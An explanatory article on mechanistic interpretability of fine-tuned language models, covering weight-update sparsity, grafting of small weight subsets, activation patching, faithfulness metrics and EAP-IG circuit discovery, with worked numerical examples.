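# Sparse task pathways in fine-tuned language models, and the part played by middle-layer MLPs and attention heads

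## What fine-tuning changes, and what it means to locate a task in a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of general text. Anyone who has the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can then train it further on a narrower task, such as translating software manuals or refusing dangerous requests. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

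Fine-tuning clearly can give a model new behaviour, but it is much less clear where in the model that behaviour sits. It could be spread across billions of weights, or it could depend on a few parts that a researcher can name, inspect and perhaps remove. Deciding between these possibilities requires some knowledge of what the parts are and a careful definition of "depend on".

### Inside a transformer block

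Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same structure. Llama 3.1 8B, which is often used in this field, has 32 blocks, so its middle layers are roughly blocks 11 to 22.

At every token position the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each block reads the list and adds to it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps in essentially this form:

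x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each block adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final list is the starting list plus what every block added. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed to an answer.

The attention step consists of several attention heads working side by side, and it is the only place where information moves between token positions. A head has four weight matrices. The query matrix Q turns the current position's list into a sort of search term, and the key matrix K turns each earlier position's list into a label. The better a label matches the search term, the more attention that position gets. The value matrix V extracts what to copy from there, and the output matrix O writes it into the current position's stream. In symbols, with d the length of a key:

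attention weights = softmax( (xQ)(xK)ᵀ / √d )

head output = attention weights × (xV) × O

Softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Q and K therefore determine how much a head attends to each position, and V and O determine what information it moves from those positions.

The MLP, or feed-forward layer, handles each position separately. Its first matrix W₁ expands the position's list of numbers x′ into a longer one, a simple non-linear function σ damps or passes each entry, and a second matrix W₂ shrinks the result back to the original length: MLP(x′) = σ(x′W₁)W₂. One entry of the longer list, together with the weights leading into and out of it, is a neuron. Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate, but what follows applies to them too.

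The remaining part is LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each step takes it as input, to keep the numbers in a workable range. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations to keep them simple. This is usually harmless, but it makes the sum slightly inaccurate. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one large contribution changes the scale of everything that later parts receive.

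### What training does to the weights

If θ₀ is all the weights of the base model and θ₁ is all the weights after fine-tuning, then whatever the model learned during fine-tuning is in the difference, Δ = θ₁ − θ₀.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In the supervised version, the trainer supplies example answers, and the algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make those answers more probable.

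LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains an addition to chosen matrices, ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) uses LoRA at rank 32. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which has about 16.8 million entries, this means training only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the total. Adding the product BA still changes nearly all of the matrix's entries slightly.

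Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning differs in its training signal. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Researchers often include related methods such as DPO, which train the model on pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance. These methods work with either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

Sparsity and low rank are different properties of a matrix. A matrix with ones down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is sparse but has full rank (none of its rows is a combination of the others), while a matrix filled with ones has rank one but no zeros. LoRA forces weight updates to have low rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning produced sparse updates instead. Most entries did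 not change, yet in four models they checked, the updates had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

### Three things that "sparse" can mean

One meaning is that few weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues define the sparsity of an update as

sparsity = 1 − (number of non-zero entries in Δ) / (number of weights)

and count a difference of at most 0.00001 as zero. On that measure 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same in the publicly released reinforcement-learning models they examined. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. So the common remark that fine-tuning barely touches the model is, taken literally, true of one kind of training and false of the other.

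Even for reinforcement learning, the count of unchanged weights partly reflects how computers store numbers. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest visible update at roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 in one step to register, and typical learning rates for this kind of training are nearer 0.000003. The gradients are dense, but rounding hides most of the resulting updates. The same paper cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when training is done purely in 32-bit numbers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision only amplifies an underlying bias towards changing some weights over others, since the optimiser keeps its own running totals in 32 bits. The two papers could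 both be right, but the percentage of unchanged weights is, on its own, poor evidence of where a skill is located.

The second meaning is that few weights are enough. A mask m has a one for each chosen weight and a zero for every other weight. The model θ₀ + m⊙Δ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, is the base model with the fine-tuned values of the chosen weights copied in. This copying is called grafting. If the grafted model performs the task, the chosen weights are sufficient. If fine-tuning changed only 5% of the weights, that 5% is sufficient, because copying it rebuilds the fine-tuned model. But a small sufficient set does not imply that few weights changed, since training can change every weight even when a tiny fraction of the changes is enough for the task.

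Sparsity can also mean that few components are necessary, which is the meaning that matters most for locating a mechanism. A component here is a head, an MLP layer or a neuron, and it is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Sparse weight changes do not imply this kind of sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread fairly evenly over almost every matrix, so the changes touch practically every component. One also cannot find the important components by looking for the biggest changes. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the size of the internal change in a layer was only weakly correlated with that layer's causal importance for the task.

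A toy model shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose a model has ten components with 100 weights each. Fine-tuning changes all 1,000 weights slightly, but only two components, A and B, end up contributing to the task. Each adds 1 to a signal, and the model performs the task whenever the signal is at least 1.

| Components working | Signal | Task performed? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | yes |
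| A only | 1 | yes |
| B only | 1 | yes |
| neither | 0 | no |

Every weight changed, so the update has a sparsity of zero. The 100 weights of A are sufficient for the task, and so are the 100 weights of B. No single component is necessary, because if either one is knocked out, the other can still perform the task. Someone who tested components by removing them one at a time would therefore conclude that this model has no mechanism for the task, although restoring them one at a time would reveal two complete mechanisms.

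If the threshold is raised to 2, each component becomes necessary and neither is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the earlier case as an OR gate and this one as an AND gate, and note that both occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate. Backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job, behave like an OR gate. They usually compensate only partly, and in one study the paper cites, they made up about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 points to the right answer's score might lower the score by only 0.6.

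Showing that a set of model components is sufficient and necessary for a task is also informative only if the set is small. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a whole model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

### Removing parts and swapping them

All the tests of components share one recipe. Let F be some measure of the behaviour, say the score of the correct answer. Replace a component's output o with another value õ, leave the rest of the computation to run, and record

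effect = F(with õ in place of o) − F(with o)

The methods differ in what they use for õ.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset. If a neuron averages 5.0 across ordinary text and outputs 5.2 on a given prompt, mean ablation removes only the 0.2 specific to that prompt, whereas zero ablation removes the full 5.2, including a constant that later parts may rely on for reasons unrelated to the task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both methods can push a network into states it would never reach on real text, where a breakdown may reveal little about normal operation.

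Activation patching addresses that objection by taking õ from another real run. Within one model, the researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies a component's output from one run into the other. Copying from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, which they call noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

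The usual score for a restoration is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With 98% accuracy on the clean run, 4% on the corrupted run and 51% after the patch, recovery is 47/94, or one half. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used this formula on small two-layer transformers trained to copy either the first or the last token of a string. In models whose early training was mostly on the last-token task, restoring one input to the second attention block brought back part of the last-token behaviour. When they ablated the whole block, accuracy on that task was still 99.1%. So the block could contribute to the task without being necessary for it, roughly as in the toy model.

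A high restoration score can also mislead because a late component's input contains the results of all the computation before it. Patching that component carries those results over too, so a single late component can look like the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what such a patch finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

Patching can also run between two models, and for fine-tuning this is the more direct experiment. The prompt stays fixed. The researcher copies activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model to see whether the new behaviour appears, and then from the base model into the fine-tuned one to see whether it goes away. Loos and Eberle did both with the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters fine-tuned with LoRA. On Llama-3.1-8B they came across a real case of "either will do". They had trained the model to reason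 step by step even when told not to, and the habit transferred to the base model with the stored keys and values, yet it also survived in the fine-tuned model when they swapped those out. (The base model already did this at a noticeable rate, so the case is less clean than the toy.)

Activations that are sufficient for a task in a patching experiment are sufficient only in combination with the rest of the receiving model. If patching a few activations makes a base model answer in German, most of the ability to produce German was already in the base model.

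### Scoring a pathway, and comparing two of them

A pathway, or circuit, is a set of components together with the connections through which they pass information from input to output. Researchers can search for one by hand or let an algorithm prune away connections that seem not to matter. Faithfulness then measures how much of the behaviour survives when the pathway runs alone. Arora and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside the pathway and compute

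faithfulness = (pathway alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model prefers the right answer by 4.0 points, the fully ablated model by 0.5 and the pathway alone by 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the pathway ablated. A perfect pathway scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In the first toy model, component A alone scores 1 on both, which indicates redundancy that faithfulness alone would not reveal.

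On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues got close to perfect values on both scores with about 200 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The pre-trained model could already do this task, so the result shows that small pathways exist, but not that fine-tuning creates them.

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two pathways with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one training run yields heads {3, 7, 8, 12} and another yields {7, 12, 20}, they share two out of five and the similarity is 0.4. Whether 0.4 is high depends on how much of the model each set contains. Two random sets will score about 0.33 if each contains half of the model's components, but about 0.005 if each contains 1%.

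Li and colleagues compared the attention heads that mattered for their fine-tuned tasks with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The highest overlap they reported was 16.66%, for GPT-2 Small on a question-answering dataset, with 24 induction heads and 109 important heads. These numbers imply that 19 of the 24 induction heads were also important for the task. That is roughly what chance would produce, because GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, and a random draw of 24 would include about 18 of the 109 important ones.

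### The claim under examination

The claim is that a sparse pathway carries a fine-tuned task, and that middle-layer MLPs and a few attention heads are its critical parts. The first part is close to the accepted view in interpretability. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) describes model behaviour as often governed by sparse subnetworks of attention heads and MLP neurons. The second part, about location, is more specific and more doubtful. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), one of the most closely related works, attributes 58.4% of the measured effect to MLP blocks and 41.6% to attention. The trained LoRA matrices in that experiment were only in the attention layers, on Q, K and V, so the MLPs contributed by passing on changes made there, without being changed by training themselves.

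*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, sets four tests for showing convincingly that a circuit produces a behaviour: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. For a fine-tuned task, the first two tests should run between the base and fine-tuned models, because otherwise the pathway may already have existed in the base model. The tests also need a control. Li and colleagues, for example, checked that corrupting their chosen connections hurt performance far more than corrupting the same number of random ones. To show that the pathway lies in the middle layers, equally large sets of parts from early and late blocks must do worse. Damage to the pathway should also spare unrelated abilities, because a model that can no longer produce sentences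 will fail at almost any task.

The claim would be weakened if the pathways were sufficient but not necessary, and there are already signs of this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the necessity of circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and found it substantial for addition and some multiple-choice questions, but near zero for Boolean logic and for a standard test of identifying which of two named people receives an object. The claim would also be weakened if quite different pathways worked equally well, because then no particular head or MLP could be called critical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such pathways in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Neither result concerns fine-tuning, so they cast doubt on the claim but don't refute it. The most direct evidence against it would be a fine-tuned behaviour that survives the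 removal of its supposed middle-layer parts, or one that fails just as badly when a researcher removes a random set of the same size.

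## Finding the few weights that are enough for a task

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* as a way to find where a model stores a newly learned skill. They reported that fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, carried nearly everything the model had learned from a task. The idea that a fine-tuned skill is contained in a tiny subnetwork owes a lot to this result. How far the result extends to fine-tuning in general depends on details of the experiment that are easy to overlook when only the number is repeated.

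### How the method picks the weights

The grafted model is again θ₀ + m⊙Δ, which adds the fine-tuning changes Δ to the base model's weights θ₀ wherever the mask m is one. It is not trained further, so it reflects what ordinary fine-tuning did to the selected weights.

The difficulty is finding m. Nobody can try every subset of 85 million weights, and a list of zeros and ones gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore give each weight a trainable score S and pass it through a sigmoid, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They also start from a rough guess b, a mask of the 0.001% of weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning, and let the scores revise it:

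m = b ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − b) ⊙ σ(S)

The mask value m is σ(S) for a weight outside the guess, so a high score adds the weight, and 1 − σ(S) for a weight inside the guess, so a high score removes it. The scores start low enough that σ(S) is almost 0, so the mask starts almost equal to the guess, b. The search then takes 100 gradient steps on the task's loss, changing only the scores. Taking so few steps keeps the mask small.

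As an illustration, suppose a model has four weights. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, and the total should be 1 on a typical example of the task.

| Weight | Base value | Fine-tuned value | Change | Input | Effect of the change on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
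| 4 | −0.35 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The base model's total is 0 and the fine-tuned model's is 1. Weight 1 changed the most, so the starting guess is (1, 0, 0, 0), but grafting weight 1 alone gives a total of only 0.08.

Now set every σ(S) to 0.01, which means S = −4.6. The mask becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the total is 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.92, or about 0.088. If the loss is (1 − total)², its slope with respect to each score is

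−2 × (1 − 0.088) × effect × 0.0099

where 0.0099 is the slope of the sigmoid at that point, and the sign flips for weight 1 because its score removes it. The four slopes come to 0.0014, −0.0126, −0.0036 and −0.0004. One step with a learning rate of 400 raises the score of weight 2 from −4.6 to about 0.5, which puts its mask value at 0.61. Weight 3 only reaches 0.04 and weight 4 stays at 0.01. After rounding, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the grafted total is 0.78.

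A learning rate of 400 is very high, and the real experiments used ten million. Such high rates are probably needed because the sigmoid is nearly flat where the scores start, which makes the gradients tiny.

Weight 1 also survived, although it adds very little, because nothing in the procedure penalizes keeping it. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the closest follow-up, drops the starting guess and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the mask values. With a penalty of 0.1 per selected weight, the best mask in the example is weight 2 alone, with a total of 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, compared with 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 for weights 1 and 2 together.

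### What a few thousand weights recover

Panigrahi and colleagues worked mainly with RoBERTa-base, a small model that reads a whole text at once and fills in blanks, unlike the next-token predictors that dominate today. They fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They phrased each task as a blank to fill and trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest standard optimiser. For twelve of the tasks they report results with 4,096 training examples per class:

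| | Fine-tuned model | Graft of at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single-sentence tasks | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy, two-sentence tasks | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| Calibration error, single-sentence tasks | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Calibration error, two-sentence tasks | 13.2 | 3.6 |

(For the two paraphrase tasks the accuracy figure is really an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses.)

On all twelve tasks, the graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With only 64 examples per class, it kept 93% to 94% on three tasks. This measure is generous because random guessing already gets some answers right. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. The graft therefore kept 96% of the accuracy but 91% of the gain over random guessing, which is still a large share for one weight in ten thousand.

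More training data did not require proportionally larger grafts. With up to 50,000 examples per class, roughly ten times as many as before, grafts of 0.03% passed the 95% mark on the four datasets tested.

Grafting the weights that changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse than the learned mask when the graft was small. Grafting the biases (the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix) also worked badly, even though BitFit, a method that trains only the biases, reaches 87.8% on QNLI, practically the same as full fine-tuning. When all the weights are free to change, the biases of the resulting model don't carry the skill, so training only certain weights can teach a model a task even if full fine-tuning wouldn't store the skill in them.

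Panigrahi and colleagues also tried the method behind the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained alone to the same performance. This method sets the unselected weights to zero instead of returning them to their base values. Without retraining, the model failed even when it kept 90% of its weights. A graft is therefore a small edit to the base model that works only if the other 85 million weights keep their base values.

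Two further results suggest that grafts capture something cleaner than full fine-tuning does. First, grafted models are better calibrated. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across confidence levels, fell on QNLI from 10.2 points with full fine-tuning to 1.0 with grafting. Second, grafted models can transfer better to related datasets. When models trained on QNLI or on the sentiment of news phrases were tested on four differently built datasets, the fully fine-tuned ones averaged 69.9% and the grafted ones 80.1%. Grafting helped little or not at all when the new dataset resembled the old one, as with two collections of film reviews.

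Good transfer is weak evidence that the grafted weights hold the skill, because blending, which selects no weights, can transfer about as well. In a blend, every weight moves part of the way from its base value to its fine-tuned value. Panigrahi and colleagues take the transfer result as a sign that grafting isolates the core of the skill, but any method that stays close to the base model may have some of this effect. When they compared the two methods on one pair of inference tasks, the best blend reached 79.6% on the new task and the best graft 80.0%, although the graft did better on the original task (84.2% against 80.5%). On another pair, the blend did better.

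### Where the selected weights lie

For most tasks, the selected weights cluster in RoBERTa's middle layers; news-topic classification (AG News) is the exception. Most of these weights are in the attention value matrices, the first matrix of the MLP, and LayerNorm. This is some of the earliest evidence for the claim about middle layers, but the evidence is weaker because the LayerNorm weights in the grafts are spread evenly over all layers, and the distribution of value and MLP weights across layers differs from task to task.

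LayerNorm rescales the stream, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. RoBERTa-base has 12 blocks with two LayerNorms each and a stream of 768 numbers, which makes 36,864 such weights, or about 0.04% of the 85 million. Yet these weights supply a large part of the graft, so the search must select them at a far higher rate than other weights. A study by He and colleagues found an even stronger preference. With their version of the search on the same model, most of the selected weights were in LayerNorm. Different tasks used different layers, and the only general pattern in depth was that early layers rarely appeared. They suggest that LayerNorm has to adjust because the fine-tuning text differs from the pre-training text.

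Two similar searches on one model agree about LayerNorm but disagree about how central the middle layers are. Changing a LayerNorm scale also affects all the input to the next attention step or MLP, at every token position, so it can't show that the skill is located in a particular head or neuron. Both results count where the chosen weights lie. To show that the middle layers are special, one would have to restrict the search to early, middle or late layers in turn, with the same number of weights each time, and compare the grafts.

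### The effect of the optimiser

The most serious limit on the original result is the choice of optimiser. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a single task with AdamW, a standard choice for training language models, they could not find a sparse graft that performed well. (AdamW models trained on several tasks at once did have them.)

They don't explain why, but the way the two optimisers work suggests a reason. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few weights with large gradients can account for most of the change. Adam-type optimisers divide each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A weight with a small but steady gradient then moves about as far per step as one with a large gradient, so the change is spread over far more weights.

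Sparse grafts came back when they added an L1 penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

loss + 0.001 × (sum of |θ₁ − θ₀| over all weights)

Such a penalty pulls every weight toward its starting value with equal force, however little the weight has moved. Weights that contribute almost nothing to the task tend to return to their starting values, while the useful ones keep their changes. This penalty acts on the weights during fine-tuning, whereas the one He and colleagues use acts on the mask afterwards.

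SGD and AdamW reached similar accuracy in these experiments once the embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) was frozen. The same model can thus learn the same task about equally well whether or not the search can find a sparse subset of weights that is enough for the task. The 0.01% figure is therefore better read as a property of the model, task and training recipe together than of sentiment classification or fine-tuning in general. The usual recipe today is closer to the one for which the search found no such subset.

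The mask search evidently can't build the skill out of just any set of weight changes, since it failed on the AdamW models, where it was equally free to choose weights. This helps to answer the objection that the search could have learned the task by itself, using the weight changes as raw material. That was possible in principle, because choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits of information, and a two-class training set with 4,096 examples per class contains only 8,192 labels.

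### Grafting in decoder models

RoBERTa-base is a small, old model that classifies text rather than generating it. The evidence for decoder models, which predict the next token, is thinner. Panigrahi et al. report that GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its weights to recover 95% of its accuracy, five times RoBERTa's share. He et al. keep 1% of the weights and recover about 99% of fine-tuned performance on twelve language tasks. They say that in GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the selected weights are also found disproportionately in LayerNorm, and the layers they fall in also vary.

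More recent work on decoders grafts much larger pieces or selects something other than weights. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) copies chosen groups of weights to trace how models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning, and attributes part of this retrieval to attention output matrices and feed-forward layers near the end of the network. These are later than the middle layers, but recalling a fact is also a different task from classifying a sentence. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) replaces every weight in a span of layers of an instruction-tuned model with weights from a matching reasoning-trained one, and slides the span through the network two layers at a time. Keeping the span's width fixed is a good control for location, but replacing whole layers can't show that a few weights are enough. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized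 Parameters Localization* (2026) covers LLaMA-2-13B and several Qwen2.5 models. Its masks use activations to select channels, which are single entries in the lists of numbers that layers compute.

None of these repeats the original experiment, and nobody seems to have published a weight-by-weight graft at 0.01% in a modern decoder of several billion parameters fine-tuned with AdamW. The evidence for the strongest form of the sufficiency claim therefore still comes from 2019 models.

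### How many weights change under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to change only a small share of a model's weights, even when no one searches for a sparse set. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports that 5% to 30% of weights change across seven algorithms. Two months earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues had published the same range for the same seven algorithms, with many of the same models. Both papers also give the same breakdown for one training run, with 20% of the weights updated, 8% changed and then reverted, and 72% untouched. Because of this overlap, the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

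The share of weights that change varies widely within that range. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model but only 4.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-R1-Zero differed from its base model in 14% of its weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

The totals also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.00001 for every weight, regardless of its size. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.000105 therefore counts as unchanged, even though it has grown by 5%, many times the smallest step that bfloat16 can store at that size. *The Path Not Taken* instead uses a relative threshold of 0.1%, which in effect tests whether the stored bits differ. On its selection of newer models, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights and supervised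 fine-tuning between 81% and 99%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the range of 5% to 30% no longer holds.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the share of weights left unchanged depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model would already write, rather than on reinforcement learning itself. About 90% of the weights stayed the same when they ran supervised training on correct answers the model had written itself, but only about 7% did when they looked at DPO on answers unlike the model's own. Removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it).

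### Rounding and small learning rates

Training on text close to the model's own output may lead to small updates, many of which are rounded to zero. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the sparsity disappears in 32-bit training, and that the 32-bit models performed identically to the bfloat16 ones.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same thing in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under five reinforcement-learning set-ups. Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and converts it to bfloat16 to run the model. The sparsity appeared in the converted weights but not in the master copy.

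An Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.000003, the weight of 0.02 from the earlier example needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* measured this effect in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The master copy stores these small movements, and some of them eventually add up to a change in the bfloat16 value, so more weights change over a long run than in a single step.

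Low learning rates are therefore part of the explanation, and that study needed them because rates above about 0.000005 made reinforcement learning unstable. *The Path Not Taken* raised the learning rate, instead of switching to 32-bit training, so that more updates would register, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

Researchers still dispute whether the weights that visibly change form a meaningful pattern. *The Path Not Taken* reports stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output matrix, often in the same places across training runs. It also finds that the changes tend to avoid the positions that dominate a matrix's main directions. Rounding alone might produce some of this, because smaller weights need smaller updates to change visibly. When the researchers rotated the weight matrices in a way that preserved the model's behaviour, the agreement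 in where updates land disappeared. They took this as evidence that the model's geometry influences the pattern. But rotation also changes which entries are large, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding.

### Why a weight that moved need not matter

Suppose the changed weights could be identified perfectly, with no rounding. They would still not be the weights that matter. For small changes,

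change in loss ≈ sum over all weights of (slope of the loss for that weight × change in that weight)

A weight that moves by 0.5 where the slope is 0.01 contributes 0.005, while one that moves by only 0.02 where the slope is 2 contributes 0.04, eight times as much. Weight 1 in the four-weight example is like the first of these: it moves a lot but contributes little. This is why small grafts made from the most-moved weights performed poorly. Adam-type optimisers make movement a worse guide to importance because they even out step sizes.

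Scale is another reason to distinguish the two. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 5% of the weights is 400 million. That share is 500 times as large as a RoBERTa graft's, and the count doesn't show which of those weights the behaviour depends on. It may not depend on any particular ones. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only a random 1% of the weights and matched or beat full training in three models, with random subsets that barely overlapped.

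The two kinds of sparsity can involve very different weights, as LayerNorm shows. Its weights are among the first that a graft selects, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly ever changes them. Rounding may again be the reason. A LayerNorm scale starts at 1, and a weight near 1 has to move by about 0.004 to register in bfloat16. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes around 1,300 steps in the same direction. A researcher who searched for a skill only among the visibly changed weights could therefore miss LayerNorm, even if its 32-bit values had been moving throughout training.

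## How pathways differ before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can check whether fine-tuning changed how a model does a task by extracting its pathway before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two. This is more direct than counting changed weights, which can't show such a change. Researchers who have compared pathways disagree. Some found that fine-tuning strengthens a pathway the base model already had, while others found that it keeps most of the components but changes many of the connections between them.

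### The model as a graph

To extract a pathway, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embeddings and the final output. Every block adds to the residual stream and every later block reads from it, so each node has an edge to every node after it. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs but 32,491 edges, partly because each head reads the stream separately for Q, K and V.

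The search also needs pairs of prompts, as in activation patching. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by a verb such as "are", with the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by one such as "is". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. A researcher can then patch one edge at a time with its value from the corrupted run and measure how far the metric falls. For GPT-2 Small this takes 32,491 runs per pair of prompts, and larger models have far more edges.

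### Scoring edges with EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of this work by estimating the effects from gradients. Let zᵤ be the output of the sending node u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. The loss L is the metric with its sign reversed. The score of the edge from u to v is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input, on the clean prompt)

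EAP scores all the edges using two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimate fails when the loss is flat around the clean prompt and steep further away. Suppose a node outputs its input, capped at 1, and the loss is the negative of that output. An edge supplies an input of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at an input of 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge 0.

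Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. The result is EAP-IG:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1 … m of the gradient of L at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. With m = 5, and assuming the edge's value changes in proportion to the embeddings, the node in the example receives 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes at these values are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. Multiplying that average by 0 − 2 gives a score of 0.8, much closer to the true effect. Hanna and colleagues found that any number of steps above two worked about equally well, and chose five.

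The next step is to choose which edges to keep. The simplest rule keeps those with the highest scores, ignoring the sign so that parts that work against the right answer are also included. This can leave edges with no path to the output, so Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the strongest edge leading into a node they have already included. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) repeats its analysis with the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.85.

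Hanna and colleagues calculate faithfulness much as Arora and colleagues do, but they put corrupted values instead of averages on every edge outside the pathway. In most of their six tasks, EAP-IG found pathways at least as faithful as those from plain EAP, and often much more faithful. EAP-IG still only approximates real patching, though. One task tested which of two named people receives an object. When the metric was the difference between the two names' scores, the faithfulness of EAP-IG's pathways levelled off at about 0.6, while that of pathways built from real patching passed 0.8.

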